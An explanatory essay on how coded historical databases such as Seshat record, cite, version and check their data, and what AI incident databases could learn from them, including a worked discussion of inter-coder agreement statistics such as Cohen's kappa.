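# Coded Historical Databases such as Seshat as a Model for a Public Record of AI Incidents

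## What is a coded historical database, and what would a public record of AI incidents need from one?

A coded historical database stores what scholars have written about past societies as standard values that a computer can count and compare. Researchers read the books and articles on one society and answer a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether it had irrigation, bronze weapons or a god who cared about human morality. They enter each answer as a value such as "present", "absent" or "unknown". Seshat: Global History Databank does this for a worldwide sample of societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, as Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Seshat* (2020).

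Editors of AI incident databases do a similar job, mostly with news stories. An AI incident is, roughly, an event that implicates an AI system in harm, and several organisations now keep public lists of such events. Anthropologists and historians have been developing ways to code messy texts since at least the 1930s, and have debated them for nearly as long, so editors of AI incident databases can learn from their methods and mistakes.

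### How a paragraph becomes a code

Whether a society had irrigation is among the easiest of these questions. The historian W. W. Tarn discussed irrigation in the Greco-Bactrian Kingdom, a Greek-ruled state in Central Asia, in *The Greeks in Bactria and India*. A Seshat researcher summarized Tarn's pages in two sentences, which say that the kingdom's wealth and many cities depended on extensive irrigation and a wetter climate, and that the Greeks maintained and expanded the Persian networks. Seshat's list of 468 irrigation records reduces this to the word "present", alongside the kingdom's dates (256 to 125 BCE) and a citation to pages 101 to 105 of Tarn.

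The word "present" is the code, which is the standard value for one question, or variable, in one case. The person who assigned it is the coder, though a language model can also do the job. Coders follow a codebook, which defines each variable and gives the rules for coding it. These entries can be very short. The only rule on Seshat's *Irrigation System* page is that the system must be "polity owned", by either the community or the state. A polity is a politically independent society with a start and an end date, and it is Seshat's unit of analysis. A code's provenance is the record of its source, its coder, its reviewers and the dates of any changes.

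Other cases take more judgement. For the Kidarite Kingdom (388 to 477 CE), the coder had a source on the large canals of the earlier Kushan period, and reasoned that at least some of them must have stayed in use. The code is again "present", but with a confidence tag, a label for how firmly the coder holds it, that marks it as inferred. For two early Chinese cultures the coders had one and the same sentence, about progress in hydraulic technology under the Shang dynasty. They coded Erligang as "present", by inference, and the older Erlitou as "unknown", adding a query: 'Any "progress" before the Shang?'

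The strangest pair of Seshat records covers the Hmong of southern China, one for 1701 to 1895 and the other for 1895 to 1941. Both rest largely on the same ethnographic passages, which describe some Hmong groups growing rice in flooded terraces and others practising shifting cultivation on dry slopes. Yet Seshat codes irrigation as "present" in the earlier record and "absent" in the later one. The codes differ because the coder of the later record decided to code for one subgroup, the A-Hmao, who were shifting cultivators, and assumed that shifting cultivation did without irrigation, not because the farmers gave up irrigation in 1895. Readers can learn this from the note, but anyone who downloads only the codes will see an apparent loss of irrigation at the end of the nineteenth century and may look for a cause.

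### From Murdock's files to Seshat

The American anthropologist George Peter Murdock did more than anyone to start this line of work. In 1937 he and others at Yale began the Cross-Cultural Survey, which compiled data on 150 societies. According to *The Murdock Legacy* (White and Brudner-White, 1988), the aim was to let anthropologists test and falsify theories against evidence from the whole world. This was provocative because the dominant American school, under Franz Boas, studied each society on its own terms and denied that there were historical laws to find.

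Murdock published a sample of 565 societies in 1957 and a summary of the much larger Ethnographic Atlas in 1967. The Atlas now covers 1,291 societies and more than 90 traits, with an emphasis on kinship and marriage, as Kirby, Gray and colleagues report in *D-PLACE* (2016), their paper on an open database that includes it. *The Exceptions and the Rules in Global Musical Diversity* notes that Murdock did most of the coding himself, with field researchers supplying or correcting some codes. White and Brudner-White credit him with having digested well over 10,000 ethnographic books and articles. A great deal of later research therefore depends on how one person read those sources.

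Counting more societies does not always give better evidence, because neighbouring groups inherit and borrow customs from one another. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor once counted nearly 200 cases of Australian Aboriginal groups in support of a single hypothesis, but these amounted to far fewer than 200 independent confirmations. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised the objection. It shaped the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which Murdock and Douglas White published in 1969. They divided the world into 186 cultural provinces, chose the best-described society in each, and tied it to a particular community and date. Murdock and White explain in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* that the sample was small enough for other scholars to code in full. Nearly a hundred studies have since added more than 2,000 variables to it. Because these studies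 code the same societies, a researcher can compare one scholar's codes for warfare with another's for child-rearing.

Each entry in these collections typically describes a society at one moment, or at most two, as Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna point out in *The Database of Religious History (DRH)* (2023). Such data might show that irrigation and centralised government tend to occur together, but not which came first. Seshat, which the library of the University of the West dates to 2011, addresses this by coding successive polities in the same region over centuries or millennia.

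The Database of Religious History, or DRH, followed in 2012. It relies mainly on specialists, who answer long questionnaires about a religious group, place or text. By February 2023 it had 1,000 entries from 488 expert contributors. Its editors let disagreement stand: Slingerland and colleagues describe a search for "Paul" that returns five entries on roughly the same early Christian movement, each with its own name, map and dates. (Some of the contributors would object to calling it Christian at all.)

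Researchers use such data to ask questions that no single case can answer. Kirby and colleagues give examples such as whether polygyny is associated with women's contribution to labour, whether raised houses are more common where it rains a lot, and whether communal land tenure always comes before private tenure. Seshat's founders wanted to test rival theories about how agriculture, warfare and religion contributed to the growth of large societies. Other uses are more exploratory. In *Database of Religious History awarded largest grant*, a University of British Columbia article, a project member describes running a simple clustering algorithm on the DRH's answers. The algorithm grouped the world's religions roughly as an expert would, with the Abrahamic faiths on one branch and Greek religion and other polytheistic traditions on another.

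### Incidents, reports and capability events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its makers had to decide what each row would record. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind it, explained the choice of "incidents" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk to a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" excluded intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" were not events. "Crashes" and "recalls" were too specific.

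The current definition of an incident in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The editors record what public documents allege and do not rule on every factual claim, so an early entry about a Microsoft chatbot is titled "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter".

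Other bodies define incidents differently. In May 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, settled on a definition that requires direct or indirect harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate class, "hazards". A near miss may therefore be an incident in one database and a hazard in the other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that the field had reached no consensus as of July 2025.

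The main public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which anyone can submit a report for human review, and the OECD's monitor, which tracks incidents in the media. An incident report is one document about an incident, often a news article, and one incident may have many reports. In 2024 the AIID held more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents, or about four per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports. Counting reports as incidents would overstate the number of harmful events several times over.

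A capability event is a dated occasion on which an AI system is shown to do something it had not been shown to do before. It need not harm anyone. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997 was a capability event but not an incident. Deep Blue had already won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, so whether the coder should record 1996 or 1997 depends on how the codebook words the capability.

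### The same mess in two fields

Kirby and colleagues list the obstacles that had held back comparative work on cultures. The data were scattered across anthropology, linguistics and ecology. Different authors used different names for the same people, drew the boundaries of a "society" differently, and described different places and years. For example, the Pumé of Venezuela get about half their living from farming and pigs in the Ethnographic Atlas, but live entirely by hunting, gathering and fishing in a separate database by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. The difference comes from the sources rather than an error by either author. The Atlas draws on a study of Pumé along one river, and Binford relied more on work with Pumé of the savanna.

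AI incidents have a version of each of these difficulties. The records are scattered. McGregor counts about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents, and dozens more that cover related matters such as data breaches, online child safety and consumer products. The boundaries between incidents are also unclear, since a wave of deepfake scams using one celebrity's face could count as one incident or several hundred. Galton's problem applies too, because thirty articles that repeat one wire story amount to one piece of evidence.

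Coverage is uneven in both fields. In the Atlas, 69 per cent of societies have a focal date between 1900 and 1950, and North America and Africa are overrepresented. A list of AI incidents that editors build from the news will underrepresent whatever journalists pay less attention to. Incident editors are also at a disadvantage because they may have only a week-old allegation that the company denies, whereas a Seshat coder usually starts from the work of a scholar who has already weighed the evidence.

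People nonetheless want to count AI incidents, with good reason. McGregor asks whether AI is getting safer on a "miles traveled basis", and gives the example of self-driving cars, which may become safer per mile while total accidents rise because more of them are on the road. Answering the question requires a measure of use as well as a count of harms, and the count has little value unless its entries mean the same thing from year to year.

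### What makes a record auditable

Most people who use such a count will not have helped make it. They need an auditable record, meaning one where an outsider can trace each code to its evidence, see every change, and repeat the coding. A database can easily meet one of these requirements while failing another.

Traceable evidence means that each code leads to a particular passage in a particular source. Seshat's record for Monagrillo, an ancient culture in Panama, codes irrigation as "absent", and beside the code it quotes a scholar, with a page number, on the lack of evidence for dams or large canals in the region. But of ten consecutive entries in Seshat's irrigation table, eight have a code and no description. One of the eight is the British Empire from 1850 to 1968, coded "present". That is presumably correct, but an outsider has to take it on trust, although Seshat promises on its *How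 we work* page to link all data to scholarly sources. News pages about AI incidents can also move or vanish, so a link alone may not be enough, and the database would have to keep a copy.

Both kinds of database need to make changes visible because their contents keep changing. Historians publish new findings, and courts and companies release new facts about old incidents. The rules for inclusion can change too. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under what it calls a "growing rule set". That is sensible for a technology that keeps producing new kinds of harm, but it makes trends hard to interpret. If the number of recorded incidents doubles between two years, an analyst has to know whether more incidents happened or the editors began accepting kinds they had previously rejected. A log of who changed what, and when, would help settle this. A frozen release, which is a dated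 copy of the whole database that nobody alters, would also help because other researchers could rerun an old analysis on the same data.

Repeatable coding means that a second person, given the same sources and codebook, can redo the work and compare results. Kirby and colleagues advise anyone who plans to use their data to try this by recoding a random sample of societies from the original ethnographies. The codebook therefore has to contain the rules that coders actually used, including awkward decisions about particular cases. A newcomer with only Seshat's one-line definition of irrigation would not arrive at "absent" for the Hmong after 1895, but would with the coder's note about the A-Hmao, which also gives a critic something specific to object to.

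## How does Seshat turn scholarship into a coded, cited and versioned record?

Seshat's researchers began by choosing places, because they could not code every society in history and a list of famous ones would have been mostly empires. They divided the world into ten regions and picked three "natural geographic areas" in each, such as a river basin, a coastal plain or an island, averaging about 10,000 square kilometres. *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2020) explains that the researchers wanted one area in each region where centralised, stratified societies developed early, one where they developed late, and one in between. In Europe these are Latium (the country around Rome), Iceland and the Paris Basin.

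An area's boundaries stay fixed while the polities that hold it change. The researchers list those polities in order and code each one as a whole, including the parts outside the area. The Achaemenid Empire of Persia appears in the list for Upper Egypt with two sets of dates, 550 to 331 BCE for its existence and 525 to 405 BCE for its hold on Egypt. The Roman Empire held several of the areas, but Seshat stores its codes only once.

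Turchin and colleagues sample this history once a century and leave out any polity that held the area only between two century marks. The Egyptian dynasties that ruled between two Persian occupations, from 404 to 343 BCE, qualify because they cover 400 BCE, while a longer-lived kingdom that lasted from 395 to 305 BCE would not. Their list for Upper Egypt skips from 343 to 305 BCE, omitting Alexander the Great's conquest, presumably because no century mark falls in the gap.

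They also split long-lived polities into phases, usually of no more than three centuries, so that one code does not cover too much change. This is a rule of thumb, and Seshat's irrigation table lists the Karkota Dynasty as a single polity from 625 to 1339. Where an area held many independent villages or small chiefdoms, the researchers code them together as a "quasi-polity", an area of broadly shared culture. The codes then describe a typical village pieced together from several sites, and perhaps no actual village fits every code.

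The project began adding areas in 2017 and reached 35. Seshat has since moved beyond this scheme to a fuller collection that includes adjoining regions. This helps anyone looking up a particular society, but it worsens Galton's problem, so an analyst who wants roughly independent cases may have to go back to the original areas.

### Splitting big questions into small ones

The researchers also have to decide what to ask about each polity. They hold a workshop on one topic, such as ritual or agricultural productivity, with historians, archaeologists and other specialists, and agree on a draft set of variables. Research assistants try the draft on several societies in consultation with experts. After both groups have suggested changes, the assistants apply the variables to the whole sample. By 2020 the codebook had more than 1,500 variables, though Turchin and colleagues wrote in their introduction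 to Seshat that only about 500 were being actively coded.

Where possible, Seshat asks coders for a number, such as a city's population. Otherwise, it breaks a broad concept into features that a coder can mark as present or absent, such as whether merchants used coins. It avoids questions such as "how complex was this society, from 0 to 10?" *Translating Knowledge about Past Societies into Seshat Data* (Turchin, 2018) argues that coders are more likely to disagree when a variable is vague, abstract or in need of much interpretation. A 0-to-10 score would also be very hard to source. Historians write about populations and coins, but none has rated the Kushan Empire's complexity as 7 out of 10, so a coder would have nothing to cite for that score.

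For example, Seshat's *Egypt* page on the Thebes-Hyksos period (1720 to 1567 BCE) has six variables for money. The coders marked articles used as money as "present", marked paper currency, local coins and foreign coins as "absent", and did not know whether tokens were used. The sixth variable covers precious metal. Analysts can later combine such answers into a score, and a critic can then see what went into it and object to a single component.

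The drawback is that a present-or-absent code doesn't record amount. The source for the Kushan Empire, which ruled parts of Central Asia and northern India, reports 35,000 to 38,000 square kilometres of irrigated land along the lower reaches of two rivers. For Ming China, the only description in Seshat's irrigation data is a short note about "water gates" for moving water into a city by hand. Both records are coded "present" and tagged "confident". Ming China certainly had irrigation, so the code is right, but the evidence given for it is weak, and an analyst who uses only the codes will see no difference between the two records.

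Splitting a concept does not always make it easier to code, either. Seshat has eleven variables on moralising religion, including whether supernatural enforcement of morality is "certain" and whether moral concern is "primary". These are high-inference variables, which means that coding them takes interpretation. To code "primary" as present or absent, a coder still has to decide what believers in a past society thought their gods cared about most.

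Sometimes the researchers find a better definition for a variable after they have coded many polities with the old one, and assistants then have to recode them. Turchin acknowledges that this takes time and that old codes "sometimes linger in the databank" until somebody comes across them. Until then, two polities can have the same code for a variable even though their coders used different definitions. The fields that Seshat documents for each record do not include the codebook version, so a user would have to guess from the record's dates which definition the coder used.

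### From the first pass to the Data Review Board

Coding a polity begins with an expert, who suggests standard texts and helps to settle the dates. A research assistant then works through the texts and enters whatever is easy to find. If the assistant can't find an answer quickly, they stop looking and add the question to a list. Senior researchers train the assistants and check their decisions. Seshat's founders first planned for experts to enter all the data, but soon dropped the idea.

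The assistant next takes the list of questions to experts on the polity. The experts interpret ambiguous passages, point to obscure publications and fill gaps from their own knowledge, which Seshat cites as a "personal communication". In a final phase, they review the assistant's other codes.

When experts disagree, the coders are supposed to enter every answer. For instance, scholars put the population of Memphis, the largest settlement in Egypt's Old Kingdom, at either 30,000 or 50,000, and the 2020 data include both figures. An analyst can then run the same test with each figure and see whether the choice affects the result. Keeping both seems clearly better than entering the average of 40,000, which neither side believes.

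A second assistant checks every data point before anyone uses the data in a statistical analysis. This should catch slips such as a wrong date or a code in the wrong row. It is a weaker check than having two people code the same society separately, because the second assistant sees the first one's answer and may accept it if it seems reasonable.

The last step is review by the Data Review Board, which Seshat describes as the senior team with final responsibility for the data published in a particular paper. It usually includes all of the project's directors. The board scrutinises the assistants' initial decisions, sends doubtful codes back to experts, and makes sure that assistants apply the conventions consistently across regions. Its members are generally working on the paper that depends on the codes, so the board is not an independent referee. Historians have also disputed whether the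 project followed its stated process for a 2019 paper on moralising gods.

### The codes and their tags

Seshat's coding protocols allow six codes for a present-or-absent variable: "present", "absent", "absent to present", "present to absent", "unknown" and "uncoded". The two transitional codes are for features that appeared or disappeared. Turchin and colleagues discuss a related case, in which scholars know that a polity acquired iron smelting sometime between 300 and 600 CE. The coder marks iron smelting as absent before 300, present after 600, and "either absent or present" in between. This last code differs from "unknown" because scholars know that the change happened and roughly when.

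A separate column holds the confidence tag, which is "confident", "inferred", "suspected" or "undecided". Coders used to combine the code and the tag, as in "inferred present", and they relied on punctuation for much of the rest. An asterisk stood for an inference and curly brackets for a disagreement. Seshat's *Code book* (2021) has a section on incorrect punctuation, which suggests that coders made mistakes with this system. With two columns, an analyst can easily count every "present", or only the confident ones. Seshat's tables on political crises and transfers of power still merge code and tag.

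The tag "inferred" covers a wide range of confidence. Under the rule in the 2020 report, coders use it when they lack direct evidence but can confidently infer the answer, for example because iron smelting is attested both before and after the period in question. The irrigation records for the Kidarites and the Hephthalites, a nomadic people who ruled nearby, are both coded "present" and tagged "inferred". The Kidarite record roughly fits the rule, since big canals rarely vanish within a century or so. The Hephthalite record does not fit, because its coder cited nothing and wrote that the Hephthalites "may also have had some interest" in the irrigation systems of the lands they conquered, perhaps only for tribute.

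For numerical variables such as population, the coder enters a lower and an upper figure, leaving out values that are possible but unlikely. The range should correspond roughly to a 90 per cent confidence interval. If scholars know the exact figure, the coder enters it twice or leaves the upper field empty. If both fields are empty, the value is unknown. The tag then matters a great deal, as three populations from the coding protocols show:

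| Polity | Lower figure | Upper figure | Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubaid-period Iraq | empty | empty | suspected | The coder suspects that the value is unknown, and a senior researcher should check |
| Isin-Larsa period, Iraq | empty | empty | undecided | The coder had a description and a reference but did not settle on a value |
| Neolithic Yemen | empty | empty | confident | The coder is sure that the value is unknown |

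These three statements mean different things. "Unknown, confident" means that specialists do not know, so more reading is unlikely to help. "Unknown, suspected" means that one person did not find the answer, and a better-read colleague may well have it. The present-or-absent equivalent of the Isin-Larsa row is "uncoded" with the tag "undecided", which means only that nobody has finished the coding. The evidence may already be in the description. None of the three means that the feature was absent or that the population was zero, but deleting the tag column turns all three populations into the same blank.

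Under the 2020 rules, only an expert could code something as unknown, and an assistant could only code it as "suspected unknown". The current protocols are looser. A coder who is sure can tag an empty number as confident, though such entries normally need some review too. Suspected unknowns can last for years. The Thebes-Hyksos polity was already in the 2020 release, and its page still has at least five, including whether its armies used dogs or breastplates.

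Another kind of gap has no code at all. Seshat has social complexity data on 619 polities, according to its home page, but only 468 irrigation records. So about 150 polities have no irrigation record, or more if some polities have several. Someone who downloads only the irrigation data would not see that these polities are missing.

### One record, from the book to the row

The Kushan irrigation record is one of the better ones. It cites A. R. Mukhamedjanov's chapter on the economy of Central Asia in the Kushan age, from a UNESCO history of the region published in 1994. A Seshat researcher copied four quotations from the chapter, each with page numbers. They describe canals that brought nearly all the main provinces of Central Asia under cultivation, an irrigated area along the lower Amu Darya and Syr Darya four times as large as today's, the route of water from river to field, and the tunnels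 and aqueducts that carried it.

From this the researcher produced a row with the code "present" and the tag "confident". The row also contains an identifying number, the polity's name and dates (35 to 319 CE), and the quotations as the description. Two fields for marking the code as disputed or uncertain are both set to "false". Two more, for the years to which the code applies, are empty, so by Seshat's convention it applies to the polity's whole lifetime. If the Kushans had started to irrigate only in 150 CE, the researcher could have entered that year.

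An outsider with access to a library can check most of this, but not ownership. Seshat's definition requires that the polity or its communities owned the system, and none of the four quotations deals with that. The code is very probably right, since it is hard to think who else would have owned an aqueduct across a ravine, but the coder left that inference unstated. The coder of the Northern Wei, a Chinese dynasty, was more careful, and wrote "polity owned? Presumably" and tagged the code as inferred.

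The Kidarite record reuses the first of the four quotations and adds a sentence of inference, so one page of one chapter supports two rows, a confident one and an inferred one. If Mukhamedjanov was wrong about the canals, both rows are doubtful, and an analyst who treats them as two pieces of evidence counts one scholar's judgement twice.

The names and dates are harder to find. According to its software documentation, Seshat has fields in every record for the curator, the creation date, the date of the last change, whether an expert has reviewed the code, whether the Data Review Board has reviewed it, and whether the code is final. These are close to what an auditor would ask for, but the public data feed for irrigation includes none of them. The website does mark values that an expert in the case has approved, but an outsider still cannot tell from the Kushan row who coded it, who checked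 it or when.

The curator named on a coded record may not be the person who coded it. Seshat keeps a list of research assistants and experts for each polity, and its software has a command that updates the curators of coded records from the polity's experts. A name added this way identifies someone who worked on the polity, but not necessarily the person who read Mukhamedjanov and entered "present". A single date of last change also doesn't show what the code was before or how many earlier changes there were.

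Corrections now go through the website. Members of the public can create an account and suggest edits, outside experts can review records and comment on them, and Seshat's own researchers can approve or reject changes. Researchers can discuss a proposed edit in "private comments", which are visible only to people with the right permissions. It is unclear how they reach a decision, because Seshat's guide for researchers has a "TODO" note where it should explain the approval process. If two specialists argued about the Hmong, a reader would see the resulting code and any note they left, but not the argument.

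### From a wiki to an SQL database

Seshat's researchers have also changed the software that holds the records. *DACURA* (2018), by Peregrine, Brennan and colleagues, describes a program that the project used to populate and manage its data. Dacura stores facts as a knowledge graph, a web of linked statements such as "this polity had irrigation", instead of the rows and columns of a conventional database. In 2018 Seshat published its data through a browsable interface built on such a graph. The project also had a wiki, and it drew the Equinox2020 release from a March 2020 copy of that wiki.

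Seshat's code repository shows that the present website runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used program for conventional (SQL) databases. During the move to this site, the developers had to deal with records in which someone had written a description, often with references, but had never picked a code. They gave these records the code "uncoded" and the tag "undecided", which made it clear that the work was unfinished, where a blank had been ambiguous. They also changed the entry form so that nobody can leave a present-or-absent field empty again.

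### Releases, frozen and otherwise

Seshat's *Data* page describes three ways to get the records. The project publishes each article with a "replication dataset" containing the data behind it. It periodically publishes a larger snapshot of the variables and polities it considers well curated. It also offers a live feed with the newest version of everything.

The first big snapshot under the current system was Equinox2020. It contained 47,400 records on 374 polities and 136 variables, or about an eighth of the nearly 400,000 values that Seshat then held. The spreadsheet left out the descriptions and references, which readers had to look up in the online browser. This was convenient for statistics, but it meant that most analysts would use a file that lacked the evidence for its values.

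Seshat's downloads page shows that the project updated Equinox2020 six times under the same name after releasing it on 20 March 2020, the last time in December 2021. Most of the entries amount to "minor issues fixed" or "minor updates", with no list of the codes that changed. The October 2021 update revised the religion variables, the most contested part of the database. Two researchers who used "Equinox-2020" could therefore have worked with different data. Turchin and colleagues had foreseen this problem and told users to specify the version in any analysis. In 2022 the project deposited a packaged version in Zenodo, a public research archive, where it has a permanent identifier.

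*The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release*, by François, Chalstrey and colleagues, presents a successor that builds on Equinox2020 and covers variables the project has used in publications or expects to use soon. Seshat keeps Equinox2020 available so that others can replicate work based on it. The newest snapshot, Polaris-2026, is a spreadsheet with separate sheets for general information, social complexity, military technology and other topics. Seshat publishes it with the scripts that generate it and compare it with Equinox. This improves on "minor issues fixed" because an outsider can run the comparison and get a list of differences, but they would still have to look elsewhere for the reasons.

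The downloads page still lists Equinox-2020 as the current release, so someone who goes there first could easily start a project with six-year-old data.

Seshat's home page lists 8,880 general records, 25,075 on social complexity and 17,537 on warfare. The total of 51,492 records on 152 variables is slightly more than Equinox2020 has and far fewer than the 400,000 values in the old databank. The new site probably carries mainly the curated variables, with much of the older material still unfinished or unreleased. It also has newer collections, including about 3,450 transfers of power and 1,900 incidents of political violence in the United States. The entries for these incidents are short and give a date, a place, a type, a number of deaths and a source, so they look much more like a list of AI incidents than the irrigation data do.

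The live feed is the best place to find recent corrections, but it is a poor basis for replication because its data can change. Seshat's *Datasets* page links to code that rebuilds some of the published datasets, in some cases by drawing on the feed, and notes that users can update them this way. If a researcher changed the later Hmong record from "absent" to "present", a script that draws on the feed would then produce a different dataset, and anyone who had not saved the old data would find it hard to work out why.

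## How is agreement between coders measured, and what does a good score prove?

Citations and frozen releases show an outsider what Seshat's coders decided, but not whether another coder with the same books and codebook would have made the same decisions. To test this, researchers ask two or more people to code the same cases separately and compare the results. Inter-coder reliability is the degree to which their codes match. Seshat had published no agreement scores by 2019, and the checks by its second assistants are not independent enough to produce them.

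The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of cases to which both coders gave the same code. But careless coders can do well on it. If physical harm is rare among AI incidents, two coders who write "no" for nearly every case will get a high score even if neither has read the reports.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this, now known as Cohen's kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

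κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of cases on which the coders agreed, and Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

### Two sets of a hundred incidents

Suppose two coders read two sets of 100 incidents and code each incident "yes" or "no" for physical harm. Harm is rare in one set and common in the other.

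| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 2 | 46 |
| Only coder A says "yes" | 4 | 4 |
| Only coder B says "yes" | 4 | 4 |
| Both say "no" | 90 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the rare-harm set, each coder says "yes" 6 times and "no" 94 times. If they had assigned those codes at random, both would say "yes" in 0.06 × 0.06 of cases and "no" in 0.94 × 0.94, which adds up to 0.8872. They would therefore agree by chance on about 89 incidents, which leaves about 11 on which they could do better. They beat chance by about 3, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.29. In the common-harm set, each coder says "yes" 50 times, so they would agree by chance on 50 incidents. They beat that by 42 out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.84.

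The low kappa points to a real problem. Each coder found physical harm in six of the rare-harm incidents, but they agreed on only two of the ten that either coder marked as harmful. Anyone who compared only the totals would think they agreed perfectly.

One remedy is to report agreement on each code separately, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of times both coders chose "yes", divided by that figure plus the number of disagreements. In the rare-harm set, agreement is 4/12, or 33 per cent, for "yes" and 96 per cent for "no". In the common-harm set, it is 92 per cent for both.

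In their own example, two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 per cent, but only one of those agreements was a "no", and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", but left the seven disagreements unchanged, and kappa rose to 0.77.

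Kappa can also understate agreement. If one coder says "yes" to everything, chance agreement equals observed agreement whatever the other coder does, and kappa is zero. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where annotators checked the output of a system that looks for AI harms in social media comments. Nearly all of the output was correct, and some of their kappas were 0.000 despite high raw agreement.

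For such cases some researchers prefer a coefficient called Gwet's AC1. Its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one code comes to dominate, as *ragR* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, explains. For the rare-harm set, AC1 is 0.91, compared with a kappa of 0.29. The difference comes entirely from a different assumption about what guessing would look like. Nobody observes chance agreement, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, so a researcher who replaces kappa with AC1 is measuring something else. The AC1 figure is correct but rather unhelpful, since the coders disagree on most of the incidents that anyone would want to count. The four raw counts are more useful than either coefficient, and a database could easily publish them.

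### Degrees of harm and changing teams

Many variables have more than two codes, and sometimes the codes have an order, such as "no injury", "minor injury", "serious injury" and "death". Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "serious injury" and "death" the same as one between "no injury" and "death". Weighted kappa gives more credit the closer the two codes are. With four categories, the linear version gives two-thirds credit for codes one step apart, one-third for two steps and none for three. The quadratic version gives eight-ninths, five-ninths and none. Both versions apply the partial credit to the observed agreement and the chance agreement. Because they can produce different scores from the same codes, researchers need to say which they used.

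Cohen's kappa also requires exactly two coders who both code every case. A volunteer project rarely works like that. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of coders, ordered categories and gaps where someone skipped a case. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the rare-harm set, the coders disagreed on 8 incidents and about 11.3 disagreements would be expected by chance, so alpha is 0.29, almost the same as kappa. When the team changes, researchers sometimes average the kappas of every pair of coders. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers use these statistics, objects that this mixes up differences between pairs of coders with agreement about the cases. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups, avoid this problem.

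### What counts as a good score

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Agreement between the rare-harm coders would be "fair" and agreement between the common-harm coders "almost perfect", though both pairs might be the same two people working equally carefully.

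These labels are conventions, and no calculation shows that coding becomes good enough for research at 0.61. Other scales have different cut-offs. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary" and note that their kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on two others.

The labels are also more precise than a small sample justifies. Suppose coder A changed one "no" to a "yes" in the rare-harm set, on an incident coder B had already coded "yes". Kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42, and the label would change from "fair" to "moderate". James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every score. The 95 per cent interval for the rare-harm kappa runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, or from worse than chance to "substantial".

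How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the codes. Some errors that are acceptable in a rough list of incidents for journalists to browse would be unacceptable in a ranking of companies by the injuries their products cause. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to choose the threshold before they measure agreement, so that they are not tempted to lower it afterwards.

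### Good scores from poor coding

Conry-Murray and colleagues also simulated several ways to inflate a score, which they call "kappa-hacking". In one simulation, six mediocre coders had an average group score of 0.64, but the best pair among them reached 0.70, a threshold that many researchers use, in 52 per cent of the runs. A team could therefore often pass by reporting only its best pair. Repeating the test until the coders pass also inflates the score, as does testing them on cases they have already discussed in training.

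Missing data can distort kappa even more. When simulated coders chose their codes at random, kappa was about zero, as it should be. The researchers then made a quarter of the cases "missing", which both coders could easily recognise, and kappa rose to 0.30 although the coders still guessed at the rest. The same can happen in AI incident databases because news stories leave out so much. Two coders will readily agree that an article does not give the victim's age, and this agreement can hide much disagreement about who was to blame.

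Leaving missing cases out of an agreement score is not always right, because choosing between "absent" and "unknown" may be the hardest judgement a Seshat coder makes in the whole record. It would be better to report one score for whether the coders agreed that there was enough evidence, and another for whether they agreed on what it showed.

Coders who see each other's work will agree more, and Conry-Murray and colleagues class it as fraud to present such codes as independent. Coders may also agree because they share a source, which is more innocent and harder to avoid. If two coders read the same wire story, which wrongly reports that a warehouse robot injured a worker, both will code "yes" for injury. Their agreement is evidence that the story is clear, but not that the worker was injured.

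A test that gives every coder the same documents also leaves out the work of finding them, which is a large part of the job. Murdock and Binford would probably have agreed about the Pumé if they had been given the same study, so the test would not have shown why their databases differ.

A kappa score also doesn't measure whether coders agree on the list of cases. A kappa for physical harm compares two coders' ratings of the same 100 incidents, but editors may disagree about how to divide a wave of deepfake scams into incidents before they code anything. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend a separate test of whether coders divide up the material in the same way.

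*Measurement Without Validity* identifies four papers that applied agreement statistics to repeated runs of a single language model. Because there is no second coder, the statistics measure how consistent the model is with itself.

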